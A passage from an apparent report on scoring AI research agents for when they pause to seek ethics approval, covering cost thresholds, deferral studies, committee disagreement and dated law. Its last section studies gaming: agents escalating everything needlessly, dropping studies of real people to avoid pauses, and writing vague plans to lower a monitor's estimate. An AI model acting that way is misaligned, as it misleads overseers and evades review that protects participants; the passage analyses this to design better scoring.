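That decision somewhat supports the argument that an agent's questions don't count as interaction because no person asks them, but it is a risky precedent. The firm also considered the customers' identities not readily ascertainable, and the Common Rule's definition of interaction includes communication as well as personal contact. A journal could reasonably reject the same argument about a chatbot that talks to each participant for 20 minutes.

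Facebook's mood experiment had a similar reception. *PNAS*, which had published the paper, did not withdraw it but later attached an editorial expression of concern, when it was too late to give the 689,003 users a choice. The editorial accepted that a private company had no obligation to follow the Common Rule. It also noted that the journal's own policy drew on that rule, and that the data collection may not have been fully consistent with the principles of consent and the chance to opt out.

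A journal can require researchers to register a study even when the funder does not. Basic experimental studies with humans test how people's bodies or minds work. According to SRA International's *NIH Clinical Trial Reforms and the Evolving Research Transparency Landscape* (2026), NIH stopped classifying these studies as clinical trials in grant applications after May 25, 2026, and its clinical-trials policy no longer requires researchers to register them or report their results. But many still meet the definition of a clinical trial used by the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose rules require registration before the first participant joins as a condition of publication.

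A monitor that read "clinical trial: no" on an NIH application could therefore let an agent start an experiment whose results many medical journals would later refuse to publish. Registration takes little time, but it meets the editors' condition only if somebody does it before recruitment. Similarly, an ethics committee can't give prior approval to a study that has already finished.

Strict publishing rules may lead a company that can lawfully run an experiment without review to run it anyway and keep the results secret, which leaves participants just as exposed and the public knowing less. That risk is a good reason for journals to keep accepting honest explanations, but a weaker reason for the Texas company to skip review, because it can hire a commercial IRB, as some of the voice-analysis companies did. If the agent's plan mentions a paper, the monitor should ask about review before recruitment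 starts, including for the participants in England and Germany, where the law probably doesn't require it.

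## Turning triggers into a score

Developers who train or compare research agents need to score how an agent acts when its work may require approval. Each decision has one of four outcomes, depending on whether the action lacked a required approval and whether the agent paused before taking it.

| | The action needed an approval that was missing | The action needed no further approval |
|---|---|---|
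| The agent acted | Acted without a required approval (missed trigger) | Proceeded rightly |
| The agent paused | Paused rightly | Paused needlessly (false alarm) |

"Approval" here includes a determination where the institution requires one. For example, the University of Oregon's *Exempt Self Assessment Tool Instructions* bar researchers from starting exempt work until the compliance office has documented the exemption. If no committee could approve the work, the agent is scored as correct only if it stops.

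The score should count one decision per trigger, not one per tool call. If an agent sends 400 reminders without approval, that counts as one bad decision. Pausing before it sends them counts as one good decision, but the agent gets no credit for pausing once its actions can't be reversed.

### When a pause is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that the action needs an approval that is missing, F the cost of a needless pause, and M the cost of an unapproved act. If right decisions cost nothing, acting has an expected cost of pM and pausing has an expected cost of (1 − p)F. Pausing is cheaper when

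pM > (1 − p)F, which is the same as p > F/(F + M).

If F is 1 and M is 9, the agent should pause whenever p exceeds 10 per cent. If M is 99, it should pause above 1 per cent.

As long as M is above zero, the threshold is below 100 per cent, so the formula never favours acting when the agent knows that it needs approval. The threshold only sets how much doubt justifies a question. One might object that the law doesn't let anybody take a one-in-ten risk with a participant's rights, but any agent that doesn't pause before every action has such a threshold, even if nobody has written it down.

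*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives a similar rule, in which an agent escalates when its chance of being correct falls below 1 minus the ratio of the cost of escalating to the cost of an error. That rule includes a cost for every escalation because each one takes up somebody's time, whereas the formula above includes none for a correct pause because the committee had to review the study anyway. The two rules give the same threshold if the paper's cost of an error equals F + M.

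F depends on how the pause ends. According to *Implementation of single IRB review for multisite human subjects research*, expedited review takes less than two weeks at most institutions. A needless pause should be much shorter, because it ends when somebody confirms that the study needs no review. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Using an Automated Wizard to Process Minimal-Risk Research*, investigators took less than 15 minutes on average to complete an online questionnaire and get a decision on whether a study was exempt. If a tool like this cut F from 1 to 0.1, the 10 per cent threshold would fall to about 1.1 per cent, so the agent should ask far more often.

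The formula also assumes that the reviewer gets the answer right. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) derives a threshold for a junior agent that can refer its work to a senior one, and finds that the junior should escalate more readily when the senior is reliable. The same reasoning works here. If reviewers recognise only a share r of the real triggers that reach them, the threshold becomes

F/(F + rM).

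With M at 9 and reviewers who catch half of the triggers, it rises from 10 to 18 per cent.

Needless pauses can waste time and lower r. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that review quality can suffer when approval requests become too frequent or time-pressured. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) models experts with limited capacity, so the downside of referring a case depends on the current state of the system. An agent that followed the formula literally would ask overworked reviewers less often. For dangerous work, the institution should hire more reviewers instead.

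### Surveys and dangerous pathogens

A harmless survey and work that might be dangerous gain-of-function research need different thresholds. Suppose an agent has one plan of each kind, and each plan has a 5 per cent chance of lacking an approval it needs. M is 9 for the survey, because it would very probably be exempt, and 99 for the pathogen plan.

| Plan | Expected cost of acting | Expected cost of pausing | Cheaper choice |
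|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 0.45 | 0.95 | Act |
| Pathogen experiment | 4.95 | 0.95 | Pause |

A 10 per cent threshold would let both plans go ahead, and a 1 per cent threshold would stop both. An institution therefore needs a separate value of M for each kind of trigger. Its committees should set these values, because a developer has an interest in fewer pauses.

For pathogens, even an M of 99 is probably far too low. If M were 9,999, the threshold would be 0.01 per cent, and nobody can distinguish a 0.01 per cent chance from a 0.1 per cent chance by reading a plan. It is then more sensible to drop the threshold and have the review entity read every plan of a certain kind.

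### What deferral research has tested

Two areas of computer science study this kind of decision. In selective prediction, a model can give no answer when its confidence is low. In learning to defer, a system learns which cases to hand to a human expert.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models on recorded human decisions, such as whether a hotel guest cancelled or a lender approved a loan. Each model made a prediction, then either acted on it or escalated. In most tests, they told the model how accurate a simple statistical rule was for cases of that type. They used the models' choices to estimate the accuracy at which each one would escalate half the time. The estimate was 53 per cent for GPT-5-mini, 91 per cent for GPT-5-nano and above 100 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B, which means that Llama would tend to escalate even when its prediction was certain to be right.

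A developer who swaps one model for another could therefore unintentionally change how often an agent pauses. Instructions can help. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that an error was four times as bad as escalating and let it reason for longer, its share of correct decisions rose from 65 to 87 per cent. A small Qwen model, trained to write out how it weighed errors against escalation, got almost every decision right, including those on film recommendations, which its training had left out.

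However, that model took the accuracy figure from the prompt. When the prompt omitted the figure, the model made one up, and its score fell to about 84 per cent. This is a serious limitation for ethics approval, because nobody can give an agent a reliable probability that a customer survey is research.

None of this work appears to have been tried on ethics approval. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) scores the same four outcomes for content moderation and prices reviews by multiplying the reviewers' time by their hourly pay. A moderation team can get thousands of labelled comments fairly cheaply, but labelled approval decisions are scarcer and triggers that everyone missed are seldom discovered, so estimates of M and p would both be much rougher for ethics approval.

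### One experiment, two offices

The formula treats "approval is required" as a single fact, but approval may be required in one country and not in another. Suppose a games company has offices in Leeds and Malmö that share a research agent. The agent prepares an experiment for a paper on anxiety and memory, in which 200 adult volunteers solve puzzles while a countdown clock makes them anxious. Whichever office runs the study will recruit local people and test them on site. The agent is about to publish the sign-up page, but its instructions don't specify which office will run the study.

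If it is Leeds, the law probably requires no review. If it is Malmö, Swedish law requires approval, because the method is meant to affect people psychologically. A scorer could handle this in four ways:

| Way of scoring | The agent publishes at once | The agent first asks which office is running the study |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the strictest rule | Wrong for either office | Right only if it then waits for approval, even in Leeds |
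| Apply the rule that governs | Right for Leeds, wrong for Malmö | Needless for Leeds, right for Malmö |
| Score each regime separately | Right under English law, wrong under Swedish law | Needless under English law, right under Swedish law |
| Reward asking when the deciding fact is unknown | Wrong for either office | Right for either office |

Applying the strictest rule is simple and protects participants well, but it can require something impossible, because the Swedish authority has no reason to rule on a study that takes place entirely in Leeds. The Leeds office could hire an independent committee instead. Accreditation already works somewhat like this. AAHRPP expects an organisation's research abroad to give participants protection equivalent to what they would get at its main location, and to comply with local law as well. A company could reasonably adopt this policy, but if a scorer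 recorded it as English law, the agent would learn something false.

Applying the governing rule gives the most accurate account of the law. That rule can differ even within one committee. The University of Nevada, Reno's *VA Regulations and Requirements for the Protection of Human Participants* (2026) explains that the university's IRB also reviews research for the local veterans' hospital system, but that the university's policy on flexible review doesn't apply to that research. The weakness of this method is that it rewards luck. If Leeds runs 70 per cent of the company's studies, an agent that publishes without checking gets full marks 70 per cent of the time. A large enough M would still give the careless agent a bad score over many cases, but the careful agent would also lose marks every time it asked about a Leeds study.

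Separate scores keep all the information, which would suit a developer that sells the same agent in several countries. But training usually needs one number, and an average of the English and Swedish scores describes neither country's law. The developer can avoid averaging by reporting the scores side by side and letting each customer use the one that applies. That doesn't help the games company, whose agent has to determine which score applies today.

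Rewarding the agent for asking a question fits this case best. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) explains why with a small example in which the right answer depends on two facts. The machine has one and a human expert has the other. Handing the whole decision to the expert can be worse than asking for the missing fact and combining the two. In the games company, the agent has the study's design and the office manager knows whose study it is, so neither can decide alone.

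Asking a short question also has the lowest expected loss. Suppose the loss is 1 for an unnecessary review (F), 9 for missing a required review (M) and 0.1 for asking. If there is a 30 per cent chance that the study is Malmö's, the expected loss is 2.7 for publishing at once, 0.7 for stopping for a full review and 0.1 for asking.

An agent could exploit this reward by asking about facts that are already in its files or that wouldn't change what it should do. The scorer should therefore give credit for a question only if the fact was missing from the records the agent could read, different answers would have led to different actions, and the agent acted on the reply. With those limits, the best combination seems to be applying the governing rule when the deciding fact is on record and rewarding the question when it isn't.

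### When committees disagree

A scorer also needs a label, or correct answer, for each case, and the obvious source is past committee decisions. Several studies have sent the same protocol to many committees to see whether the committees agree.

In *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review*, Trace and Kolstoe (2017) analysed three such exercises in England. Fifteen committees considered a trial of Chinese herbal medicine for urinary infections. Nine gave a provisional opinion, meaning they asked for changes, and six gave an unfavourable one. Another 20 considered a study of sleeping boxes for babies who share their parents' bed, and five gave an unfavourable opinion. In the third, researchers submitted a trial of feeding during blood transfusions in premature babies to 12 committees, which didn't know they were part of a comparison. Nine eventually approved it and three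 refused.

Review boards also disagree about which type of review a study needs. Patel, Stevens and Puga (2013), in *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval*, followed a low-risk study of nurses through 14 American hospitals. Twelve approved it by expedited review and two took it to a full meeting. *Challenges in institutional ethical review process and approval* reports that 47 of 62 sites in an international clinical study required a full meeting.

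These splits determine how often two committees, picked at random from the same group, would have given the same answer:

| Study | Split | Chance that two committees agree |
|---|---|---|
| Herbal medicine | 9 provisional, 6 unfavourable | 49% |
| Sleeping boxes | 15 provisional, 5 unfavourable | 61% |
| Premature babies | 9 favourable, 3 unfavourable | 59% |
| Nurses | 12 expedited, 2 full meeting | 74% |
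| International clinical study | 47 full meeting, 15 not | 63% |

The exercises on herbal medicine and sleeping boxes probably overstate the problem, because the committees couldn't question the researchers as they normally would. National law may explain some of the international split, but *Methodological challenges in European ethics approvals for a genetic epidemiology study* found inconsistent decisions between centres within each of three countries. It also found that one country did not let its citizens take part.

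Animal committees may do worse. Plous and Herzog (2001), in *Reliability of protocol reviews for animal research*, had a second committee review 150 protocols and found its approval decisions statistically unrelated to the original committee's. Milford, De Clercq and colleagues (2025), in *How animal ethics committees make decisions*, also note poor reliability between committees within one country.

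This disagreement matters less for a trigger score, which only needs to capture whether a study required review. The English committees disagreed about whether the studies were acceptable, but none of the reported opinions was that a study didn't need review. The 14 hospitals disagreed about the procedure, not about whether the study needed approval. A scorer should therefore use a committee's files only to determine whether the study needed review, and ignore whether the committee found it acceptable.

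The questionnaire for exempt studies provides better evidence on that question, because its developers compared its decisions with those of the IRBs at ten universities. The tool and the IRBs agreed on 81 per cent of the 264 studies that the tool fully processed. At least ten of the disagreements arose because a university was stricter than the federal rules, and up to 23 because investigators had misunderstood the exemption categories. Without these disagreements, agreement might have reached 94 per cent. But the tool had already set aside many difficult cases, the kind an agent is most likely to get wrong. In 120 of them, investigators seemed to be struggling with the definitions of "research" and "human subjects".

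Inconsistent labels limit how accurately an agent can predict ethics decisions. Even an agent that always predicted the more common decision would match a randomly chosen hospital in the nurses' study only 86 per cent of the time, so a 90 per cent target would be impossible. Inconsistent labels also make a trained scorer pause too often. If ethics offices wrongly demanded review in 5 per cent of harmless cases, a scorer that learned accurately from their files would give every harmless case about a 5 per cent chance of needing approval. With a 1 per cent threshold, it would pause all of them.

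For triggers with a low threshold, an institution should therefore have several people label each case and discuss their disagreements. The label should state whether the requirement comes from the law or from the institution's own policy, so that a cautious university's policy isn't mistaken for a national rule. If the labellers still disagree, the scorer can mark the case "disputed" and accept asking the ethics office as the right response. This takes a lot of work, but not every case needs a full panel. In *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025), a method for choosing which experts to consult during training matched the standard approach's accuracy with less than 40 per cent of the queries.

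### Scoring by the law of the day

A correct label can also go out of date when the rule changes. *Guidance on exempt research determination* (2014) quotes the earlier exemption for research on existing records, which applied only if the records were public or the investigator recorded the information so that nobody could identify the subjects. The current version, quoted in a worksheet from Rutgers (2025), also covers some uses of identifiable health information that HIPAA regulates. Rutgers adds its own requirement for an IRB privacy review.

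Suppose a hospital analysed 500 patient records in 2017 and kept the names. The project needed IRB review then, but the same project could be exempt today. An agent that learned from the 2017 file would pause needlessly.

A scorer should judge each action by the law in force when the agent took it. For example, if a run began on July 19, 2026, and continued the next day, the US policy on dangerous gain-of-function research can count only against what the agent did from July 20, and only where that policy already imposed a duty. Draft rules, such as NIH's planned biosafety policy, don't count.

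The record should name the version of the Common Rule that governs the study, because the date alone isn't always enough to determine it. Some studies that an IRB approved before January 21, 2019, still follow the older version because their institutions never moved them to the new one.

How officials interpret a rule can change whether a project needs approval, even when the rule's text stays the same. Patel and colleagues report that the Johns Hopkins IRB treated a project to reduce bloodstream infections in Michigan hospitals as exempt. After the results appeared, OHRP said that the hospitals should have obtained full IRB approval and patients' consent. An agent that relied on the IRB's decision to run the project would have acted correctly, because the IRB had the authority to decide and would have been responsible for the mistake.

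An agent trained for future work, however, will act under today's law. Developers who reuse an old case to train it should give the case a current date and a new label, and include the text of the current rule so that the agent doesn't rely on an older version from its training data.

### What agents learn from a bad score

An agent trained on a score will do whatever raises it, including things nobody wanted. In the earlier example of 10,000 actions, 40 needed approval, and the detector missed two of them and raised 199 false alarms. With F at 1, three ways of behaving would cost:

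| Behaviour | Missed triggers | Needless pauses | Cost if M is 9 | Cost if M is 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always pauses | 0 | 9,960 | 9,960 | 9,960 |
| Never pauses | 40 | 0 | 360 | 3,960 |
| Pauses when the detector raises an alarm | 2 | 199 | 217 | 397 |

Counting only missed triggers would give the top rank to the agent that always pauses, while counting the share of right decisions would give it to the agent that never pauses, which is right 99.6 per cent of the time. The cost-based score avoids both mistakes here, but it is sensitive to M. When M is above 249, always pausing scores better than never pausing, and an agent choosing only between the two would learn to escalate everything.

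Paired cases like those in the benchmark by Tripathi and colleagues are a good remedy if passing a pair requires the agent to proceed when an approval is on file and pause when none is. An agent that always pauses or never pauses then passes no pairs.

Half of the cases in the pairs contain a trigger, compared with only 0.4 per cent of ordinary actions in the example above. An agent trained only on pairs could overestimate how often triggers occur, so developers should also adjust its threshold using a realistic mix of work.

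A limited escalation budget deals with overuse more directly. An institution might allow an agent 50 needless pauses a month and charge heavily for any beyond that. Pauses that turn out to be right shouldn't count, or an agent might send an unapproved study on the 30th because it had used up its allowance. When an agent can't ask about everything, it should start where a pause saves the most, which is where

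pM − (1 − p)F

is largest. A survey with a 20 per cent chance of needing approval and an M of 9 scores 1.0. A pathogen plan with a 3 per cent chance and an M of 99 scores 2.0, so it should go to a reviewer first even though it is less likely to need approval.

Neither remedy stops an agent from avoiding regulated topics. If it can choose its own research question, it may learn that studies with simulated participants never lead to a pause and stop proposing studies of real people. It would score very well, and the institution would lose useful research without noticing. Tests should set the question in advance and give marks for completing the approved study. Developers can also compare the topics an agent proposes before and after training.

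Writing a vague plan is probably the most dangerous shortcut an agent can take. If the scorer estimates p from what the agent writes, the agent can lower p by not mentioning a conference paper. The label should come from facts the agent doesn't control, such as the grant file and the user's account of the project. An agent that is about to contact people without a stated purpose should lose points for not asking for one.
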